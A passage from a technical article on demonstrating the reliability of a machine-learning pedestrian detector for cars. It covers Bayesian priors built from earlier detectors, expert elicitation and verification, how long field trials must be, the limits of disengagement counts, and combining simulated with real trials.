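Selection can weaken the result further. Suppose developers abandoned another ten detectors before anyone had measured their failure rates. If all ten would have missed their goals, the true record is 17 out of 30, and the same formula gives 0.56. Such detectors can be missing from the record without anyone hiding them, because a product withdrawn early never builds up a long service record.

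The 17 successes may also be less relevant than they look. If those developers were aiming for 1 miss in 2,000, their success supports a *θ* of 0.82 for that goal but is much weaker evidence about a goal of 1 in 10,000. Some of the 17 may also have passed by luck without meeting their goals. A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 5,000, twice the rate allowed in the running example, has a 14% chance of completing 10,000 encounters without a miss.

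"Comparable" here means what Littlewood and Wright (1995) call "similar" in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*: an assessor asked to predict which of two products will be more reliable would have no preference. The products can still differ in reliability, and usually will. If the assessor expects the 20 older detectors to be more reliable because the new one has to work at night, the new one is not comparable to them.

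Littlewood and Wright also concluded that experience with earlier products improves confidence in a new one only modestly. In their example, three earlier products had each handled 10 million demands without a failure. Under most of the prior distributions they tried, the probability that a fourth product would do the same was only about 0.75. If the fourth product had already handled 10 million demands without a failure, the probability that it would handle another 10 million without one was over 0.9 in every case.

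An assessor learns more about a development process by testing more products than by testing each product more. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) show this in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, using a simplified model in which each product either never fails or fails once in 1,000 demands. Their assessor starts with a 5% doubt that the process produces perfect products at least 90% of the time. If ten products each pass 10,000 tests, the doubt falls to about 2.1%. Raising the number of tests to a million per product leaves it at 2.1%, while raising the number of products to 50 reduces it to 0.05%.

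The assessor in this example had stated a second belief about the process, a 10% doubt that it produces perfect products at least 99% of the time. With only one such belief, the assessor would learn nothing from the earlier products under the least favourable prior distribution. Perfection is an unrealistic goal for a pedestrian detector, but the same difficulty arises when an assessor tries to learn how often a process meets any other goal.

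### Asking experts

Relying on the track record alone means treating the new detector as typical of its kind. To judge whether it is better or worse, the assessor can use structured elicitation, a set procedure for turning expert judgement into probabilities. Salako and Muhammad describe one form in which experts consider possible successes and failures and state how surprised they would be to see them. The procedure is meant to make the judgement transparent and repeatable and to reduce bias, but it does not uncover a pre-existing true value of *θ*. As a precedent, the American nuclear risk study NUREG-1150 used formal elicitation for quantities with too little experimental or analytical evidence.

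Questions about surprise can expose inconsistent answers. Suppose the experts are impressed by the independent verification of the pedestrian detector and propose raising *θ* from 0.82 to 0.9. The assessor then asks how likely they think at least one miss is in the first 1,000 encounters, and they answer 30%. A detector that meets the goal of 1 in 10,000 has at most a 9.5% chance of such a miss. Even if every detector that fell short of the goal were certain to miss someone, a *θ* of 0.9 would allow an overall probability of at most

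0.9 × 0.095 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 19%.

An answer of 30% is compatible only with a *θ* of 0.77 or less. The experts have to revise one of their answers, and the assessor should record which one and why.

Consistent answers can still be too optimistic. Littlewood and Wright cite evidence that experts tend to overrate their own judgement, and recommend being suspicious when someone uses similarity to earlier products to claim more than a formal model would support.

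### Robustness verification as a first step

A verification tool can sometimes prove that no change to an image, up to a certain size, will alter the model's answer. Each proof covers a region of inputs around the original image. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) uses such proofs to form a prior, then updates it with data from operation.

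In Zhao and colleagues' example, every input is a point on a line, and all points are equally likely. The tool verifies stretches of the line around known inputs, and they conservatively assume that the model fails everywhere else. The failure probability is then at most the share of the line that the tool did not verify, and this share becomes *ε*. Because *ε* results from the verification instead of being set beforehand, it is useful only if it turns out to be smaller than the claimed bound.

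The bound holds only if the tool works correctly, small changes to an image don't change the right answer, and the model is right about the original image. If the model is wrong about the original, the proof shows only that it is wrong throughout the region. Doubt about these assumptions determines *θ*.

Suppose the verified regions cover 99.99% of the pedestrian detector's encounters, which gives an *ε* of 1 in 10,000. The assessor estimates a 2% chance of a faulty tool, a 5% chance of a wrong answer somewhere in the verified regions, and an 8% chance of a mistaken estimate of how often each kind of encounter occurs. The probability that at least one of these problems exists is at most 15%, the sum of the three probabilities, whether or not the problems are related. The assessor can therefore set *θ* at 0.85.

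Real images make this much harder. If an image consisted of only 1,000 numbers and a verified region spanned 90% of the range of each one, the region would still cover less than one part in 10⁴⁵ of all possible images (0.9¹⁰⁰⁰). A high-definition colour frame has over 6 million numbers. Nearly all possible images are noise that no camera would record, so the calculation has to weight each region by how often its images occur in use.

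Paterson and colleagues add that current verification tools cannot handle networks of the size used in many industrial applications. Developers can get further by verifying one realistic disturbance at a time. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues use the tool DeepCert to establish how much simulated fog the model tolerates before it misclassifies any image in the verification set. This is useful evidence about fog, but it doesn't cover other disturbances or scenes outside the set. For a full-sized pedestrian detector, such results are more useful as evidence for experts to consider than as a direct source of *ε* and *θ*.

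### How low the failure probability can be

The prior distribution also needs a lower limit, a failure probability that the assessor is sure the sensor cannot beat. This limit doesn't affect the worst-case result as long as the trials contain no misses, but it matters a great deal after a miss. Suppose an assessor is 82% confident that the sensor meets the engineering goal. If the prior allows a failure probability of zero, the least favourable distribution places all of that 82% on the possibility that the detector never fails. A single miss refutes that possibility, and no number of later successes can restore it.

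If the lower limit on the failure rate is above zero, a miss is very surprising but not impossible, and later successes can restore confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ failures per mile for a self-driving car, with an engineering goal of 10⁻¹⁰. The car only has to be safe enough, so the model does not need to include the possibility that it never fails.

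Salako and Muhammad justify a limit above zero partly on the grounds that even the best published detectors still make errors. They cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six data sets, a study of the gap between leading detectors and a perfect single-frame detector, and results on CityPersons, a data set with images from 27 cities. The limit could also come from an estimate of the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any model could achieve with the same inputs. For example, if a person in complete darkness produces the same image as an empty road, no model can tell the two apart.

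These studies support a limit above zero but don't determine its value. They are from the 2010s and measured errors in single images, which are far more common than failed encounters. Faulty labels may account for some of the errors. Salako and Muhammad require an argument that the task, sensing equipment, decision threshold and operating conditions are similar.

A limit that is too high makes a miss look less damaging than it should, so the assessor should err on the low side. For the pedestrian detector, the assessor might choose 1 in 10 million encounters, then try 1 in a billion to see whether the conclusion changes. Salako and Muhammad recommend lowering the limit, if necessary to zero, when the assessor is unwilling to rule out smaller values.

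### Does a good process predict a low failure rate?

The main objection to this use of development records is that no established data link the quality of a process to the failure rate of the model it produces. Zhao and colleagues tried to describe the link in their 2020 framework by dividing the failure probability into three parts:

failure probability = Bayes error + approximation error + estimation error.

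The approximation error is the gap between the best possible model and the best model of the chosen design. The estimation error is the gap between that second model and the one the developers trained. A better choice of design reduces the approximation error, and better training reduces the estimation error. But an assessor can't use the formula to work out how much a competent team or a careful labelling procedure reduces either error. Zhao and colleagues call this an open challenge and expect that assessors will have to rely on expert judgement and past experience, such as a repository of networks developed in similar ways.

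Paterson and colleagues still listed related questions as open in 2025, including how to justify the four data criteria from a safety perspective. They also distinguish the safety claims that AMLAS supports from claims about reliability or performance. Developers have applied AMLAS to a sepsis treatment recommender, a wildfire alarm and SMIRK. These applications show that people can follow the method and build a safety case with it, but not that sensors with better records fail less often.

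Experience with conventional software is of limited help. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues argue that the process standards for aircraft software are best understood as producing evidence that a program may be free of faults. Freedom from faults is plausible if the design is simple enough for its developers to have got it right, but there is no such reason to expect it of a neural network that learned to recognise pedestrians from examples.

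One reply to the objection is that the assessor needs to commit to very little. A full prior distribution assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates, and few assessors could justify one. Choosing a standard distribution doesn't solve this, because even a uniform prior adds unjustified assumptions and can be dangerously optimistic when there are few or no failures, as Zhao and colleagues warn in the 2020 framework. A partial prior needs only a statement such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³", an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor then uses whichever full prior consistent with that statement gives the most conservative result.

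Salako and Muhammad also recommend a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with other defensible values. The table below shows the results for the pedestrian detector. The last column gives the number of encounters without a miss that the assessor would need for 95% posterior confidence that the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000, assuming that encounters are independent.

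| Basis for the prior | *θ* | *ε* | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 comparable detectors succeeded | 0.82 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,600 |
| The same, but their goal was weaker | 0.82 | 1 in 2,000 | 2,900 |
| Lower bound on the success rate | 0.66 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Ten abandoned detectors counted as failures | 0.56 | 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Record given almost no weight | 0.10 | 1 in 10,000 | 5,700 |

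The reply answers only part of the objection. The worst-case calculation protects against a bad guess about the shape of the prior distribution, but not against a wrong value of *θ*. An assessor who stops after 1,600 encounters because they assumed *θ* was 0.82 will be overconfident if the development record justified only 0.56.

In this example, more testing can settle the disagreement, since even the sceptic in the last row needs only 5,700 encounters. If the claimed bound and the engineering goal were both 1,000 times stricter, the number of encounters required would range from 1.6 million to 5.7 million, and the choice of *θ* could determine whether the trial is affordable.

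## What field trials can show on their own

An assessor who gives the development record no weight can still support a claim about the pedestrian detector by running it on enough real encounters. The calculation needs only the number of encounters and the number of misses, although counting the misses correctly is harder than doing the calculation.

### How long a trial must be

Suppose the detector misses each pedestrian with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of completing *n* encounters without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor wants a trial so long that a detector exactly at the claimed bound would pass it with a probability of only 1 − c, where *c* is the confidence level. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − c and taking logarithms gives

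n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

To bound the miss rate at 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the trial needs 2,995 encounters without a miss. For any small bound *p*, the number needed at 95% confidence is about 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is close to −3, so a bound ten times stricter needs a trial about ten times longer. Raising the confidence to 99% for the 1 in 1,000 bound lengthens the trial by only about half, to 4,603 encounters.

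Even a detector that meets the engineering goal of 1 miss in 10,000 has a 26% chance of failing this test by missing someone in 2,995 encounters. The assessor can reduce that risk by planning a longer trial that allows a miss or two. Every row of the table below supports the same claim of at most 1 miss in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the detector misses 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if it misses 1 in 2,000 |
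|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% | 39% |

A detector twice as good as the claim requires will probably fail all three tests, which gives developers a reason to aim well below the bound.

The assessor has to choose the row before the trial starts. Suppose the trial is planned for 2,995 encounters, but the assessor extends it to 4,742 after the detector misses one pedestrian. A detector whose miss rate is exactly at the bound now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

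### Claims that are too strict to test

Two papers from 1993 showed that such trials quickly become impossible as the required reliability rises. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would have a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

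The number of demands matters more here than the number of hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing the same system would take 1.3 years if it received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second. They add that a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, and that someone must also check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

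Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by a Bayesian route. For an observer with no prior belief about a program that has run for *t₀* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of surviving another period as long as the test is therefore one half. For even odds of a billion hours without a failure, an observer must first see a billion failure-free hours. After 3,000 encounters without a missed pedestrian, the same observer would give the detector only about an even chance of handling the next 3,000 without a miss. Confidence in a much longer run than the trial covered requires strong prior beliefs, which need their own justification.

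Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that they had set no fixed limit on the reliability that testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Later writers had often credited them with one, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Faster computers had made much longer tests feasible by 2011, and Littlewood and Strigini thought this made doubts about the test itself more important, including whether the procedure for checking the answers can be trusted.

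The best-known application to cars is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study of how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover to demonstrate their reliability. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Putting 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ into the formula gives 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving round the clock would take more than 12 years to cover that distance (RAND, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, 2016).

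Showing an improvement takes much longer. If the cars' observed death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, they would have to drive about 5 billion miles, with some 43 deaths, before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety, at least for deaths and injuries.

### Driverless mileage in 2026

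In 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to a statement by Paddock in Automotive Fleet. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It had added about 50 million of those miles since March, and at that pace it would have passed RAND's 275 million miles within about a week.

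Those miles don't satisfy RAND's condition, because people have died in crashes involving the cars. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another car, according to federal crash reports cited in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A fair comparison has to count this death even if the Waymo car was not to blame, because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of who was to blame. With one death, the requirement rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million, which the fleet would reach in the spring of 2027 at its recent pace. With two deaths, it would be about 578 million.

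The comparison is also loose because the national death rate covers freeways and country roads, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same cities. The software has changed over those miles, so the total combines different versions of the system.

Outcomes less severe than death are easier to assess because there are more of them. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that Waymo still has too few miles for a separate figure on deaths. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in its cities would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or worse, whereas its own cars had about three, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

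### Why a sensor claim is easier to test

When the RAND study appeared, Bishop, a safety specialist at Adelard, also argued in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016) that crashes might be a better measure than deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still prevent deaths in driverless cars. By his reading of RAND's results, a claim about the crash rate would need only about a million miles, or a year's driving for 100 cars.

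Missed pedestrians are more common still. A miss causes a death only if the driver also fails to brake, the car hits the pedestrian, and the injuries are fatal, so deaths are rarer than misses and harder to count. If a test car in a city had one relevant encounter every 20 miles, it would reach 3,000 encounters in 60,000 miles, less than a four-thousandth of RAND's figure.

The shorter trial supports a narrower claim, about how often the sensor misses. To estimate deaths from misses, the assessor needs the fault tree for the whole car, including its assumption about how often the driver and the sensor fail together. Inferring misses from crashes is no easier. Waymo counts seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. This is strong evidence about the car, but it doesn't show how often one camera missed a pedestrian, since other sensors or cautious driving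 may have made up for the misses.

### Making a trial record

The formula assumes that someone can classify each encounter correctly. Salako and Muhammad describe how to build a record of these classifications for their monitor, which either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes.

For each decision, the car stores the monitor's output, the software version, the inputs needed to review the decision later, and labels for the driving conditions. This has a precedent in an American field trial of connected cars, which recorded sensor data ten times a second alongside video. Analysts later added the weather, lighting and road type.

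Reviewers then decide whether the monitor should have intervened, using a rule written in advance and without using the monitor's own score. For example, intervention is right only if continuing would have broken a stated safety condition. When the monitor allows the manoeuvre and nothing else interferes, the reviewers can see what happened next. When it intervenes, the intervention may itself prevent the danger, so a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary.

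In those cases, the reviewers have to simulate the car's original plan from the data recorded before the intervention to work out what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad cite one study that did this with data from public roads and also modelled how other road users might have responded. The answer depends on the model, so two competent teams could classify the same intervention differently.

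The table below shows Salako and Muhammad's invented extract from such a log, with the car approaching an object.

| Decision | Car's speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Monitor's output | Right answer | Basis for the right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 14.9 | 24.6 | 7.4 | Allow | Allow | Observed | Correct |
| 418 | 15.1 | 23.9 | 7.6 | Intervene | Intervene | Reconstructed | Correct |
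| 419 | 14.9 | 23.1 | 7.5 | Intervene | Intervene | Reconstructed | Correct |
| 420 | 14.8 | 22.4 | 7.3 | Intervene | Allow | Reconstructed | False alarm |
| 421 | 14.6 | 21.6 | 7.1 | Allow | Allow | Observed | Correct |
| 422 | 14.5 | 20.9 | 7.3 | Allow | Intervene | Observed | Miss |

The assessment covers only city driving on dry days, at junctions with traffic lights and at speeds of 10 to 15 metres per second. It excludes decision 418 because the car was going slightly too fast. In the full example, 50,000 decisions remain, of which two are false alarms, two are misses and 49,996 are correct.

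Two misses in 50,000 decisions give a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 8,000 on the miss rate per decision, but the 50,000 include every decision in which there was nothing to miss. If only 200 of the decisions called for intervention, the monitor missed 1 in 100 of those. The decisions are also not independent trials, since successive ones may concern the same object.

For the pedestrian detector, it is easier to establish whether a pedestrian was there, because braking doesn't change that. But braking does change the images that follow, so if the car brakes after the third image, the recording alone can't show whether the detector would have found the pedestrian in the next nine if the car hadn't braked.

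The reviewers also need to find encounters without relying on the detector. If they look only at moments when it reported a pedestrian, they will never find a miss. They could search the whole video, or pick out moments to review using a second sensor such as lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

Small errors by the reviewers matter when a trial has to support a miss-rate bound of 1 in 1,000. If they overlook a fifth of the detector's misses, a trial with no recorded misses needs about 3,740 encounters instead of 2,995 to support the same claim. If they wrongly record a miss in 1 of every 1,000 correct encounters, even a perfect detector has only a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a recorded miss. Salako and Muhammad leave these errors out of their model.

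### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the sensor runs in the field but doesn't control the car. A human drives the test car while the pedestrian detector processes the camera images and logs when it would have braked. A false alarm can't cause ghost braking, so developers can collect thousands of encounters before they let the detector control the brake. The detector's alarms also can't affect what happens next, which removes one reason for reconstructing events, though the driver's braking can still affect what happens.

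Shadow mode can't show what happens once the detector is in control. A recorded false alarm doesn't show whether the driver behind would have stopped in time if the car had braked. The trial also can't show whether drivers will pay less attention once they rely on the emergency brake, which would raise the probability that the driver and the detector fail together.

The encounters also depend on who is driving. An experienced test driver slows down near a school, so they have few sudden encounters with children there. An owner in a hurry will have more, and the detector will have less time to respond.

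The rule for storing video can hide further misses. Video takes up a lot of space, so developers may keep it only when the driver and the detector disagree, for instance when the driver brakes and the detector reports nothing. If both overlook a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, the car stores no video. If drivers overlook 5% of the pedestrians that the detector misses, the stored video leaves out those misses. They are the dangerous ones, because an emergency brake is meant for when the driver sees nothing. Also storing a random sample of all driving would catch a few of them.

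### Why disengagements are poor evidence

A disengagement occurs when a human driver takes over from a self-driving car, which does not necessarily mean the car has failed. It is still tempting to count disengagements as failures in a trial, because they are far more frequent than accidents and developers testing on American roads have had to report them publicly.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* explains why disengagements, in which control passes from an automated car to its driver, don't measure safety. Sometimes the car hands over control because it has detected a fault or a danger. Sometimes the driver takes over without warning from the car, which may be because the ride is uncomfortable or because the driver doubts the car can handle an unfamiliar situation. In other cases, neither the car nor the driver notices a danger, so there is no disengagement, and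 they avoid an accident by luck.

For a single sensor, the counts are even less informative. A takeover near a crossing might follow a missed pedestrian, a poor prediction of a pedestrian's path or a badly planned turn, and the count doesn't distinguish between them. Many sensor failures also never lead to a takeover. Suppose the detector misses six pedestrians. Lidar finds four of them, one turns back, and the driver takes over for the last, so the disengagement record contains at most one of the six failures.

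The rate also depends on the driver. As a car improves, its driver may trust it more and watch it less closely, so takeovers can become rarer partly because the driver misses problems. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that treating disengagements as a safety measure also gives companies an incentive to reduce takeovers instead of the danger. They can do that by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over. The study still finds the numbers useful for planning tests, since it could forecast future disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's data.

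Differences in reporting affect even crashes, which are easier to define. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined 736 reported crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* estimates that only 22% of them were serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to report them to the police. Comparing all 736 with police records of human crashes would have made the automated cars look much worse than they were.

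Disengagements are still useful to developers. Many are near misses, and reviewing the recordings can expose a fault before it injures anyone. To use them in a reliability claim, the assessor would have to identify the sensor's failures from the recordings, including those that didn't lead to a takeover.

### Estimating the miss rate with few labels

Reviewing every encounter is expensive, so assessors can concentrate on those where a miss is most likely. Suppose a fleet has logged 100,000 encounters, and in 2,000 of them the detector either scored close to its threshold or disagreed with lidar. An assessor labels a random 1,000 of these and a random 1,000 of the other 98,000, and finds 30 misses in the first sample and none in the second.

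Dividing 30 by 2,000 would give a miss rate of 1.5%, which is far too high because the sample over-represents difficult encounters. The assessor therefore weights each miss by the inverse of its chance of selection. Each suspicious encounter had a one-in-two chance of being selected, so it counts twice, and the estimate is 60 misses in 100,000 encounters, or 0.6 per 1,000. This weighted estimate is unbiased even if the rule for picking out suspicious encounters is poor, as long as every encounter had a known, non-zero chance of selection.

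The upper bound is much less impressive, because the true miss rate in ordinary encounters could still be about 3 in 1,000 even though the sample of 1,000 contained no misses. At that rate, there would be nearly 300 undiscovered misses among the 98,000. A single miss in the sample would have added 98 to the estimate.

To support a bound of 1 in 1,000 for the logged encounters, the assessor could label all 2,000 suspicious ones. If these contain 60 misses, the ordinary encounters can contain at most 40 for the bound to hold. To rule out more than 40, the assessor would have to label about 7,300 ordinary encounters without finding a miss. The total, 9,300 labels, is far fewer than 100,000 but about three times as many as the basic zero-failure trial requires. The extra labels are necessary because this detector misses people at a rate not far below the bound.

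Assessors can also compare sensors with one another. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, studied whether redundant sensors make it possible to estimate reliability without a reference truth. In the simplest version, the assessor calculates the share of pedestrians found by lidar that the camera missed. If lidar raises no false alarms and the two sensors fail independently, that share estimates the camera's miss rate.

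Shared failures make the estimate of the camera's miss rate too low. Suppose the camera misses 20 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters and lidar misses 100, including 10 of the same people, perhaps because parked vans hid them. Lidar finds 9,900 people, of whom the camera missed 10, so the estimate is about 1 in 1,000, when the true rate is 2 in 1,000. Comparing the two records can't reveal the error because neither sensor recorded the 10 people both missed.

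With three sensors, an assessor no longer has to assume that lidar raises no false alarms. At any moment, each sensor either reports a pedestrian or doesn't, which gives eight possible patterns. Their frequencies must add up to one, so they provide seven independent numbers. If the sensors fail independently, there are also seven unknowns: three miss rates, three false-alarm rates and the share of moments with a pedestrian present. The assessor can solve for all seven, but has no data left to check whether the sensors do fail independently. Adding a fourth sensor gives 15 numbers for nine unknowns, enough to detect some kinds of shared failure. But if all four sensors miss the same hidden pedestrians, their reports are the same as for an empty road, and only people reviewing a sample of apparently empty road could find the misses.

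## Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulated encounters cost little to run and put nobody at risk. They could shorten the road trial of the pedestrian detector, but only if the assessor knows how closely the simulated results match the real ones.

### From virtual scenes to open roads

Bloomfield and colleagues compare four test settings, which differ in whether the scene is real and whether the model runs on its final hardware. The table shows each setting for the pedestrian detector.

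| Setting | What the testers control | What may be distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual scene, model on an ordinary computer | Light, weather, the pedestrian's path, exact repetition | Image detail, camera noise, processing speed |
| Virtual scene, model on the car's own computer | Nearly the same | Image detail, and the effects of bumps, heat and a wet camera |
| Test track | The staged events, but not the weather | Variety of people and backgrounds |
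| Open road | Little beyond route and time of day | Very little in the images, but dangerous encounters are rare |

Many tests combine real and simulated elements. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a physical car responds to a partly or fully virtual scene. The car's brakes and tyres are real, but if the pedestrians are computer-generated, the test provides little evidence of how well the detector works on real people. Replayed road recordings contain images of real people, but those people can't react to the car.

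*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes each test by which of six components are real: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the positioning, the car's motion, and the computer with its driving software. For a claim about the detector, it matters most whether the sensing is real.

### Why the results can't be pooled

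A simulator can make a detector look better or worse than it is. If simulated pedestrians stand out more clearly than real ones, the detector will find people in the simulator whom it would miss on the road, which creates false confidence. If the simulator draws clothing or shadows badly, the detector may miss people because of those flaws, and developers will spend time on faults that don't exist. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which simulated failures only partly carried over to the physical system, and others in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system.

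Suppose an early version of the detector misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians on night-time roads and 500 of 100,000 in a simulator. Adding the counts gives a miss rate of 0.51%, with a 95% interval from 0.47% to 0.56%. The road trial alone gives 2%, with an interval from 1.3% to 3.1%. The pooled interval is narrow because almost all the encounters are simulated, so it mainly reflects the miss rate in the simulator. More simulated encounters would narrow it further around the wrong value.

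Assessors can't rely on a simulator's documentation to rule out such a difference. According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), existing frameworks for judging simulations, including the European rules for driverless vehicles, depend largely on what suppliers report about their own models. The frameworks also assess models one at a time, but a simulated encounter combines models of the camera, the light, the pedestrian and the car.

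Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measure or reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one type of measure, such as image quality together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes. Even those studies don't show that a particular flaw in the images causes a wrong test result.

### Correcting the real trials with paired simulations

The method of control variates uses the simulator without assuming that its miss rate is right. It works as follows:

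1. Draw encounters from the operational profile, run *n* of them on the road, and record each result *F* (1 for a miss, 0 otherwise).
2. Recreate the same *n* encounters in the simulator and record each result *G*.
3. Simulate a further *k* encounters drawn from the same profile.
4. Use the pairs to calculate the correlation *ρ*, which measures how closely the real and simulated results vary together, and a coefficient *β* = k/(k + n) · Cov(F, G)/Var(G).
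5. Correct the real average:

estimate = average real *F* − β × (average *G* in the pairs − average *G* in the extra simulations).

Take the same 1,000 night-time encounters and a different simulator. The detector misses 20 people on the road and 28 in the simulated copies, including 19 of the same people. These counts give a *ρ* of about 0.80 and a *β* of about 0.67. In 100,000 further simulated encounters, the detector misses 2.2%. The paired encounters, at 2.8%, were evidently harder than usual, so the road trial's 2% is probably too high. The corrected estimate is

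2.0% − 0.67 × (2.8% − 2.2%) = 1.6%.

This simulator overpredicts misses, producing 28 where the road trial had 20. That bias does no harm, because the formula uses only the difference between two simulated averages. But the method requires both sets of encounters to come from the same source. If the extra simulations contain more daylight, they will be easier, and the correction will lower the estimated miss rate as if the road trial had been unlucky.

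Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the variance of the corrected estimate as

(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)) · Var(F).

Without simulation the variance is Var(F)/n. As *k* grows, the factor in the middle approaches 1 − ρ² but never falls below it. A correlation of 0.8 leaves at least 36% of the variance, so each real trial is worth at most about 2.8 trials without simulation. In the example, the margin of error falls from 0.9 to 0.5 percentage points. The gain is at most 1.3-fold at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3-fold at 0.9. At a correlation of 0.8, ten simulations per real trial already give a 2.4-fold gain, most of the possible 2.8.

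Equal miss rates don't guarantee a high correlation. A detector could miss 2% of people on the road and 2% in the simulator but miss different people in each. Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, therefore compare a detector's performance on matched objects in real and synthetic images. They tested this comparison on rocks in images of lunar terrain.

Prediction-powered inference, which combines a few trusted labels with many machine predictions, uses almost the same formula. Its basic version sets *β* to 1. In the night-time example, this gives an estimate of 1.4% and removes about half of the variance rather than 63%. When the correlation is weak, the basic version can be less precise than the real trials alone. A tuned version estimates *β* from the data, as in the steps above.

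Tuning can increase the variance when there are few real trials, because the same small sample is used to estimate both the miss rate and the simulator's quality. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed results, tuning helps only if the correlation between simulated and real results exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of real trials. That threshold is 0.24 for 20 trials and 0.10 for 100. The usual calculation can give a smaller variance even when the true variance has increased. In one of the paper's experiments with 20 labelled examples, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Estimating *β* on one half of the pairs, applying it to the other half, and then swapping the halves avoids this false precision.

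### Results on cars and robots

Luo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, tested the method on a self-driving car. They paired 138 real events at intersections with reconstructions of the same scenes and added 781 simulated events. For the car's closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Reaching the same precision without simulation would have taken 807 real events. The number of simulations was the main limit on the reduction, since the formula would allow up to 99% at this correlation.

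In the same study, simulations that matched the real tests poorly barely improved the estimate. A four-legged robot followed speed commands in 200 real tests, each paired with a simulation, and in 400 further simulations. The correlation between real and simulated tracking errors was only 0.07, and adding the simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the pairs to train a model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but those 50 pairs could no longer contribute to the estimate, so its variance was still only about 6% lower than with the real tests alone.

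Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. With 60 paired objects, up to 700 additional simulated ones and a correlation of 0.72, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. The variance formula suggests a reduction of nearly half. Part of the difference probably comes from fixing *β* at 1 and from using intervals that are valid for any number of trials, which are harder to narrow.

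The robot study's sampling has a weakness. The guarantee depends on the real and additional objects having the same source, but the additional ones came from a separate library of 3D models, from which the researchers removed items unlike the real ones. Nobody knows whether the remaining objects were as hard to grasp, on average, as the real ones. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) has since adopted the paired approach for finer robotic tasks.

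### When the real trials contain no failures

These studies measured distances, tracking errors and partial scores, which vary from trial to trial. In a successful road trial, the pedestrian detector may miss no one, so every result is zero. The real results then have no variance and no covariance with the simulated ones, so *β* and the corrected estimate are both zero, however many pedestrians the detector misses in the simulator.

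Setting *β* to 1 doesn't solve the problem. Every real miss is either one that the simulator reproduces or one that it doesn't, so

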